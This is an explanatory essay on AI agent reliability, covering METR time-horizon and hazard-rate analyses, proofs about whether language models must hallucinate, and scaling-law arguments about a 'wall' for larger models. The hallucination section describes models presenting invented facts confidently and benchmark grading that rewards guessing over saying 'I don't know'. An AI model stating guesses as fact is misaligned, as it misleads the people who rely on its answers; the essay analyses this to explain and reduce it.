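METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer, using more realistic tasks, mostly in software. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has agents attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to their success rates. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length is measured in human working time, and agents often finish much faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues) put the time horizon of the best model of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put public models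 at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a very simple rule, a constant hazard, might explain the curves. Under this rule, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. The rule has the same form as LeCun's formula, with minutes in place of tokens.

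Under this rule, an agent with half-life h can do tasks of length h × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about h/70, with 99% reliability. A 27-hour horizon at 50% reliability therefore shrinks to about 23 minutes at 99%. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

The 23-minute figure depends heavily on the assumption that the hazard is constant. The table starts from the same 27 hours and applies three kinds of curve, all of which people have fitted to METR's earlier data. METR itself chose the log-logistic curve. The Weibull curve has a parameter k. The hazard falls as a task goes on if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1.

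| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Log-logistic, with the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes |
| Log-logistic, with the 80% horizon a sixth of the 50% horizon | 4.5 hours | 4 minutes |
| Weibull, with k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |

### The evidence against a constant hazard

Even METR's early results did not fit the rule exactly. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them 3.1 times shorter. The humans in METR's study deviated further from the rule. Ord noted that they succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of only 0.4%.

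Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a half-life. If the hazard declines, agents do better on very long tasks than he had predicted, but worse on short tasks that demand near-perfect reliability.

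However, the measured hazard can fall even if agents don't get safer as they work, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing each hour on half of its tasks and a 90% chance on the other half. It would complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. If the hazard were 50% every hour on all tasks, it would complete only 25% of the two-hour ones. The overall hazard appears to drop sharply after the first hour, even though it never changes within either kind of task.

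Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao proves that it can explain the whole pattern. Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fit gave a k of 0.53, close to the values Hamilton found for real agents.

Repeated runs of the same task can test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, four successes in four runs are as likely as one success on a task four times as long, so the horizon for succeeding four times out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary one. This holds even when tasks vary in difficulty, provided that the mix of difficulty doesn't change with length. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, in which the ordinary horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the four-out-of-four horizon. In Zhao's model this corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which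 would mean that the hazard rises during a task.

So the hazard can appear to fall or rise in the same organisation's data, depending on the method. Concluding that it rises also requires assuming that the early steps of long tasks are as hard as those of short tasks, which wasn't true in Zhao's arithmetic experiment. A single constant hazard for all tasks looks wrong either way, but nobody has established what should replace it. These analyses also used METR's earlier tasks, so they don't show the shape of the curve for the models that reached 27 hours.

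METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. Even the 50% figures are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it hardly affected how fast they double. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily after that. A smooth curve from 27 hours down to 23 minutes doesn't account for this flat stretch.

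Ordinary work may be harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation or from impossible requests, but it is too large to ignore when someone quotes a horizon as if it applied to any job.

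### Reliability and possibility

LeCun's formula puts no lower limit on e. A system will complete a task of n steps at least 99% of the time if its error rate per step, after repair, is below about 0.01/n, and the argument doesn't rule out reaching that rate for any particular n. It does show that accuracy that seems excellent on a short test can be useless over a long task. The same applies to a person who does 1,000 sums without checking any of them.

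A low success rate matters more or less depending on what happens after a failure. If a verifier can pick out a correct answer, failed attempts waste only computing time. An agent that transfers money or deletes files may not get a second attempt, so its 99% horizon matters much more than its 50% horizon.

Retrying also helps only if failures happen by chance. METR gives each agent six runs at every task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have had six identical results. With a perfect checker to pick out the successes, six attempts would have raised GPT-5's success rate from about one half to about two thirds. It probably failed the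 other third because those tasks required something it couldn't do, rather than because small slips added up.

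## Is it proved that language models will always make things up?

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited cases a model had invented. Some researchers have used computability theory to argue that every language model must hallucinate. Their proofs cover every possible program, but they define hallucination very broadly. Other researchers have used statistics to show that models must hallucinate at a certain rate after learning from text. These proofs use the word in a sense closer to its usual meaning, but they apply only to models that imitate their training text closely.

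### A world in which every model is wrong

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that takes a prompt and returns a reply. It assumes that every prompt has exactly one correct reply, given by a function f that some program can compute. A model hallucinates if it returns a different reply for even one prompt. The proof adapts the diagonal argument behind Turing's halting theorem.

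1. List the models as model 1, model 2 and so on, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. A program can generate a list that includes every model that runs in polynomial time, as all current ones do.
2. List every possible prompt as prompt 1, prompt 2 and so on.
3. For prompt k, run models 1 to k and pick a reply that none of them gave. Define that as the correct reply.

Model 3 is then wrong about prompt 3, prompt 4 and every later prompt. In the same way, every model on the list is wrong about infinitely many prompts, however long its training lasts. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for any single model, whatever its running time.

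The proof does not depend on what the prompts mean. If prompt 3 asks for the capital of France and models 1 to 3 all reply "Paris", the proof defines some other reply as correct. It shows that for any list of models, some possible set of correct answers would make every model wrong, but not that these are the correct answers in our world.

Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. This argument holds only for real questions whose answers behave like f, such as questions about the models' own outputs or calculations that take too long for them. One of their examples, like one of Sikka and Sikka's, is listing every string of a given length. A model that can't finish a very long list counts as hallucinating under their definition, though it may not have made anything up.

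They also consider models that can say "I don't know", and accept that such a model never hallucinates if it never answers. But if a model answers a question from outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some possible world. The same is true of a person who answers an unfamiliar question.

### Undecidable questions and finite memory

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof based on the halting problem. Suppose a model were wrong about whether a program halts for only finitely many programs. Someone could list the right answers for those programs in a table and use the model for all the others, which would make a perfect halting checker. Turing proved that no such checker exists, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

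This proof requires the model to always answer either "stops" or "runs forever". Without that requirement, errors are easy to avoid. A checker could run each program for a million steps, answer "stops" if it has stopped, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would leave many questions unanswered but never give a wrong answer.

Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a model of finite size can't store an unlimited number of facts that follow no pattern. This is true, but the limit may be very high. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits to store, so the birthdays of 8 billion people take about 68 billion bits, not counting names. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits. It couldn't use all of them to store facts, but lack of space isn't the obvious reason for it to get a birthday wrong.

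### Infinitely many errors can be rare

In practice, a model's error rate depends on how often people send the prompts it gets wrong. Suppose prompt 1 makes up half of all use, prompt 2 a quarter, prompt 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong about every prompt after the 30th is wrong about infinitely many prompts, but it makes a mistake less than once in a billion uses.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that training can make the probability of a hallucination as small as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are. This requires enough correct training examples, drawn from the same source as users' prompts.

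The method in their proof memorises, returning the stored reply to any short prompt that appeared in training and a blank reply to any other. With enough data, nearly every prompt users send will have appeared before. But for prompts of up to 20 characters from a 27-character alphabet, their formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples. They show that, without assumptions about the correct answers or the prompts, no other method can do much better in the worst case, much as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest.

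Suzuki and colleagues show that the diagonal argument can't explain why real models make mistakes, because the errors it guarantees could be too rare for anyone to notice. Common errors must come from the data or the training method. The result doesn't provide a practical way to build a reliable model.

### Does looking things up remove the limit?

Xu and colleagues say that their theorem about single models doesn't apply to a model that can consult a database or use tools, because such a model gets information about f from outside its training examples. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, a paper by Wang, Shi and colleagues from the 2026 AAAI conference, develops this idea. It describes a hierarchy of three limits, from the diagonal argument, undecidable problems and finite capacity, and proposes two ways to escape them.

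In retrieval, a model looks up information before it answers. Wang and colleagues represent the source as an oracle, an imaginary device that always returns the right answer, and prove that a model repeating the oracle's answers never hallucinates. The proof is valid, but only because it defines the truth as whatever the oracle returns, and no real database is guaranteed to be right. In their own experiment, a model with retrieval had an accuracy of about 98.6%, but it scored only 76.5% on a test of robustness in which 15% of the data was noise. A model combined with an ordinary database is still a program, so the diagonal argument produces a new f that the combination gets wrong.

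Wang and colleagues' other escape is continual learning, in which the model keeps adjusting its weights as new information arrives. They claim only that this overcomes the fixed capacity of a model that has stopped learning. Continual learning doesn't avoid the diagonal argument, because the list in that proof already includes every stage of training. In the experiment, continual learning alone was about 81% accurate. Combined with retrieval, it was about 96.5% accurate, with a robustness score of 92.3%.

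### Why imitating text leads to false statements

The statistical proofs concern base models, which have learnt to predict text but have had no further training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with an example. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

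They explain such errors by linking writing true statements to recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and of the kind found in the training text, and half are falsehoods picked at random from E plausible ones. A language model can take this test without further training, because it gives every statement a probability. It accepts a statement as true if that probability is above 1/E and rejects it otherwise.

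Mistakes on the test imply that the model will also write falsehoods.

- If the model accepts a falsehood, it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/E. A model that accepts a fifth of all the falsehoods therefore writes one of them more than a fifth of the time.
- If the model rejects true statements that people often write, it gives them too little probability and must give the remainder to something else. Suppose the statements it accepts make up the same share of its own writing as of real text. The remainder then goes to other rejected statements. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/E and few of them are true, so nearly all of the remainder goes to falsehoods.

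Adding the two effects together gives

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of true statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of real text that the model would accept and the share of its own writing that it would accept. Training on text tends to make δ small. If the model's writing contained too few of the accepted statements, raising all their probabilities together would lower the loss, so training would push the model in that direction.

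For example, a model that has never seen a person's birthday might give each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 false dates, and 1/365 is below 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It is right about every false date but wrong about the true one, so its error rate on the test is 1/2. Here δ is zero, and the formula implies that the model writes a false date at least 363/364 of the time, slightly below the actual figure of 364/365.

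### Facts that appear only once

A base model's error rate on birthdays therefore depends on how often the birthday in question was missing from its training data. Kalai and Vempala found a way to estimate this frequency, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to cover prompts and replies of "I don't know".

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once. If you hide one birthday statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the data doesn't include that person's birthday. If the next question comes from the same source as the training data, there is also about a 20% chance that the model has never seen the answer. Statisticians have long used this method, which goes back to Alan Turing, to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed.

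The exact bound assumes that birthdays are random and independent of one another. If s is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, and N is the total number of statements, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If s is 20% and there are a billion statements, the model gives a false date for at least 18.9% of questions, minus δ. With a million statements, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated model that would err on just under 20% of questions in the billion-statement case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

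Kalai and Vempala's result covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. They see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules. They say the same of facts that appear many times in training, such as the titles of published articles. Models have still invented article titles, so there must be other causes, and they suggest limited model capacity as one.

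### The price of saying "I don't know"

Kalai and Vempala say that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, despite their paper's title. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It has a calculator and a table of questions with correct answers, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The bound still holds for this system but doesn't guarantee any errors, because δ is large when a system declines to answer far more often than the writers of its training text did.

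Developers can move a language model in the same direction after its initial training. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala consider this consistent with their theory, in which later training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration.

A model that declines to answer avoids false statements but is less useful. In the birthday example, a model that declined whenever it hadn't seen the answer would answer about 80% of questions and make no errors. To do this, it would need to recognise which answers it hadn't seen. Unlike a database, a network has no list of its contents to check. It may still have information that would help, since Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that detected hallucinations from a model's probabilities, its internal state or its answers to follow-up questions.

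Other kinds of writing may involve a similar trade-off. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or miss some valid text.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. Under this grading, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it, so developers who train models to do well on these tests are encouraging them to guess.

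Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Two models answer the same 60 correctly. On the remaining 40, one model guesses and gets 10 right, while the other answers "I don't know". The penalty for a wrong answer determines which model scores higher.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
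| 9 | −200 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), or 10p − 9. This is positive only if p is above 0.9. An answer that is 95% likely to be right gains half a point on average, and one that is 80% likely to be right loses a whole point. (For a threshold of 75% the formula gives a penalty of 3, though the paper prints 2.)

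They want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because most tests would still reward guesses if a few separate hallucination tests were added instead. A search engine doesn't solve the problem either, since a model still scores better by guessing when the search finds nothing. The new rule would remove the incentive to guess, but a model would need a good estimate of p to benefit from it.

### How often current models make things up

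AA-Omniscience, a test run by the company Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, with a score of 67.

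Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it must have got about 12% wrong and given a partial answer or none to the other 9%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so Fable 5.2's rate is about 12/21, or 57%. A hallucination rate can therefore be misread if readers aren't told what it is a percentage of.

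Companies' own figures can also change. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI first announced GPT-6 Astra with a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed the figure to 2% later the same day. It also changed the figure for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates.

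The theorems don't set a minimum for any of these rates. The diagonal argument doesn't establish how often errors will occur, and the once-seen-fact bound doesn't guarantee any particular error rate for models that have had further training and can decline to answer.

The results show the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis' test, at 4%, so they gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions. But judging by their main scores, they answered no more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. LFM3-1.7B had the next lowest rate, 8%, and gave a partial answer or none to the other 92% of the questions it didn't get right.

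Answering more questions doesn't always improve the overall result. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 got about 1.8 more right and 1.8 more wrong, so its main score stayed the same.

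## Do scaling laws put a wall in front of larger models?

Training a larger model on more text usually reduces its errors. Researchers can predict fairly well how far its loss will fall by using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. According to these formulas, each further gain takes far more computation than the last, and two physicists have concluded that language models can't become reliable enough for science just by growing.

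### Power laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss follows a power law. For computation, the law is

loss = (C/C₀)^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation used in training, and C₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−α), whatever the starting point, so a small α means slow progress. Kaplan's team also fitted exponents for the number of parameters (another name for weights) and for the amount of training data. Each row of the table assumes that nothing else is holding the model back.

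| Resource | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.075 | 16% | About 10,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 20% | About 1,500 times |
| Computation | 0.05 | 11% | About a million times |

The last figure is 2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰. These numbers describe the models that people had trained by 2020. No theorem supports them, and they could stop holding for larger models or models trained in another way.

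### The part of the loss that no model can remove

A power law falls towards zero, but the loss can't, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose half of all writers finish "my favourite colour is" with "blue", a quarter with "red" and a quarter with "green". A model does best by giving the three words exactly those probabilities. With logarithms to base 2, its penalty is 1 when the word is "blue" and 2 when it is "red" or "green", an average of 1.5. A model that gave each word a third would average 1.58. The minimum of 1.5 is the irreducible loss, and a better model could remove only the remaining 0.08.

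Kaplan's team acknowledged that their trend would have to level off. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor built in:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the logarithms are natural ones. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learnt from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, of which only 0.25 is above the floor. On this account, no amount of computation would halve the total loss.

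The floor is a property of the text, so even a perfect predictor would have that much loss. If developers divide extra computation well between parameters and data, the other 0.25 falls roughly as C^(−0.15) under the formula. Ten times the computation then removes 30% of it, and about 90 times removes half. Much of the pessimism in the 2020 exponents therefore comes from measuring loss from zero rather than from the floor.

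Nobody can observe the floor directly, though. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data recovered from Hoffmann's paper and estimated the floor at 1.82, which would put Chinchilla's loss only about 0.16 above it.

Hoffmann's team also changed how developers divide computation between model size and training data. The 2020 results suggested using most of any increase in computation for a larger model, but Hoffmann's team found that parameters and data should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on about a fifth as many tokens, using roughly the same computation. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, about 3% higher than Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.5%.

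### The comparison with physics

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) compare the 2020 exponents with the scaling laws physicists use for errors in computer simulations.

Many simulations divide space into a grid. With a typical method, doubling the number of points in each direction cuts the error to a quarter. This takes twice as many points in total in one dimension, eight times as many in three dimensions, and about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. The error falls as G^(−2/d), where G is the total number of points and d is the number of dimensions.

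Physicists therefore tend to switch to Monte Carlo methods above about four dimensions. These methods estimate an average from random samples, and their error falls as G^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. Cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples, which physicists already consider computationally demanding.

Coveney and Succi round the exponent for language models up to 0.1, which they call generous. At that value, cutting the error tenfold takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. At 0.05, the figure they apply to power consumption, it takes 10²⁰ times. They grant that this scaling is good for such a hard problem. They treat a text of 100 ten-letter words as a point in 1,000 dimensions, where a grid method would be hopeless. But they think the exponent is far too small in absolute terms, and they conclude that raising models to scientific standards of reliability is "intractable by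 any reasonable measure".

The wall in Coveney and Succi's title is a metaphor. In simulation, a wall is the point beyond which extra resources make the answer worse. For example, a program can estimate the slope of a curve from two nearby points. Moving the points closer together improves the estimate until rounding errors take over and make it worse. Coveney and Succi describe the exponents of language models as "wall-free, for now" and consider the debate about whether scaling will hit a wall comparatively marginal. They claim that further improvement already takes too many resources to be worthwhile.

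### Fat tails as an explanation

Coveney and Succi also propose a reason for the small exponents. If the numbers entering a network follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, the numbers leaving it generally won't, because each layer applies a function whose graph is not a straight line. A network that turned bell curves only into bell curves would learn very little. Distributions in complex systems often have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve, so the average of a sample approaches the true average slowly. If the chance of a value above x falls only as 1/x^1.11, the error in an average of n samples shrinks roughly as n^(−0.1), compared with n^(−0.5) for a bell curve.

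So fat tails could in principle produce exponents this small, but this has not been demonstrated in language models. A distribution can be non-Gaussian without having fat tails, as in a coin toss. Coveney and Succi note that the functions inside practical transformers seem to protect against long tails, and they accept that the outcome is "highly detail-dependent". They also blame the spurious correlations that multiply as data sets grow.

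In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a less gloomy explanation, in which a network learns many separate patterns, starting with the most common. Suppose the k-th most common pattern is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.075. A network that has learnt the first n patterns then has a remaining loss proportional to n^(−0.075), which matches the 2020 exponent for parameters. A network ten times as large could learn ten times as many patterns while its loss fell by only 16%, because the new patterns are rare. Rare patterns may still be very useful, since expert knowledge doesn't come up often in ordinary text.

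Coveney and Highfield (2026) repeat the scaling argument in *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI* and recommend "Big AI", which combines machine learning with models built from physical theory. This recommendation could be sound whatever the exponents are. Their paper isn't independent support for the wall, because it relies on the earlier paper for that claim and was edited for the journal by Succi.

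Coveney and Highfield also argue that very large models have redundant parameters. The usual 32-bit format can represent only about four billion different values, so in a model with trillions of parameters, many must share the same value. But parameters with the same value can have different effects in different parts of the network, just as a letter can appear many times in a book without being redundant.

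### Loss is not an error rate

The comparison with physics works only if loss measures error the way a simulation's distance from the true answer does, and Coveney and Succi admit that it doesn't. They call loss a "pseudo-metric" because a slightly wrong prediction of the next word is often harmless and pushing the loss too low can make a model worse. They expect this difference to disappear if models have to do quantitative science and mathematics.

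Some loss would remain even there. Imagine a model that always solves a problem correctly and begins its reply with "The answer is" half the time and "We get" the other half, as human writers do. Its loss stays above zero because it can't predict which opening a writer will choose. No scaling law for loss can therefore be used to calculate how much computation a model needs to get the answers right.

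Errors in answers can also fall much faster than a power law allows. In the calculation for the million-step Tower of Hanoi, requiring the winning move to lead by one more vote made a wrong move about 99 times less likely. Coveney and Succi's arithmetic implies that achieving the same reduction through scale alone would take around 10²⁰ times the computation, even with their generous exponent. Voting reduces errors without any improvement in loss, though it doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake consistently.

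### Training that hardly changes the loss

Developers measure the loss in a scaling law after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. His post compares the pretraining loss of several models with their scores on AECI, an index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures for OpenAI's models.

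| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was mainly an attempt to improve by scale, and Coveney and Succi cite it as an example of diminishing returns. It gained 10 points over GPT-4o with a 3% lower loss. But o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Reasoning at length before answering also improves performance without changing the loss. Coveney and Succi say that their paper considers only plain language models and that reasoning models make loss an even weaker guide to performance. We can therefore infer little from their argument about the systems that have replaced the ones they studied.

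The same pattern appears over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss, although they came almost three years apart. Yet on a similar capability index from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's best score rose from 147 with o3 in April 2025 to 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro that December.

### Better recipes

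An exponent also describes only one combination of network design, training method and kind of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the best public model recipe and the best public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations. Better data brought the same gain as 12 times the computation, and better model recipes the same gain as 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, one unit of computation in 2025 achieved as much as 44 units in 2019.

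Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, a tiny fraction of what a leading model takes, so the figures may differ at full scale. They also had to compare the models on fairly easy benchmarks, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different data. And a better recipe may lower the whole curve without making it steeper, in which case the next tenfold increase in computation still brings only a small gain. But the constant in front of a power law matters in practice as well as the exponent, as Coveney and Succi themselves point out about simulations.

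The cost of using models has fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been dropping about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. This is evidence against the idea that existing abilities are too expensive to sustain, but it doesn't show that abilities no model yet has will be cheap to reach.

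### The loss figures from 2026

Until recently, outsiders could only guess how loss was changing at the leading companies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's code that the models hadn't trained on. The loss is reported as log-perplexity, which is the average loss calculated with natural logarithms (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

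According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, where this probability would be about 50%.

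These gaps are small compared with the tenfold cuts Coveney and Succi had in mind. If the 2020 exponent for computation applied to this data, getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the computation, and getting from 0.76 to 0.69 about 7 times. These estimates are rough because the exponent came from different text, but by them, companies can pay for the computation needed for large changes in ability. The scaling laws don't predict which abilities will appear at which loss, and nobody had worked that out beforehand.

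In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

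We wouldn't expect this from a power law with a fixed training recipe. If computation grows by the same factor every year, loss falls by the same percentage every year, so each fall is slightly smaller than the last. Starting from about 0.9, a fall of 0.156 in a year would need around 45 times as much computation at the 2020 exponent. Companies can't add chips at that rate for long, so better methods probably account for much of the fall. We can't confirm this from the published record because, as Raschka notes, it leaves out how much computation each model used.

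gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, which could explain part of the change. If so, the earlier trend was unusually slow, and the steep stretch may be a one-off. Anthropic's record gives this some support. Its models' loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less marked, partly because their loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

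The measurements have problems too. OpenAI's test set is small, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but suggests that nobody may have corrected for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which would affect the loss per token. Neither METR's capability index nor Epoch AI's shows a matching break in early 2026. Three METR researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use a long output, so capability can rise while loss stays flat, or the reverse.

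Even on a cautious reading, pretraining hadn't stalled. In 2025, Coveney and Succi called the gains from larger models very marginal, but the largest recorded fall in OpenAI's loss came the following year. This is evidence against treating their scaling exponents as a forecast, though it doesn't refute the exponents themselves, since the fall may owe more to better training methods than to size.

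### How much computation and text is left?

If training methods and computing prices stopped improving, the power law would make money the limit on scaling. A company that had spent $1 billion on a training run could multiply its spending by ten only five times before a single run cost about as much as the world produces in a year. At an exponent of 0.05, those five increases would reduce the loss by 44%. Coveney and Succi are right that models cannot keep improving indefinitely through greater computing power alone.

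Current models are some way from the physical limits. McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip supply as the tightest constraints. By Hoffmann's formula, this 2,000-fold increase over 10²⁶ would remove about 70% of the loss above the floor.

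Text may run short sooner. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, though the figure could be between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens.

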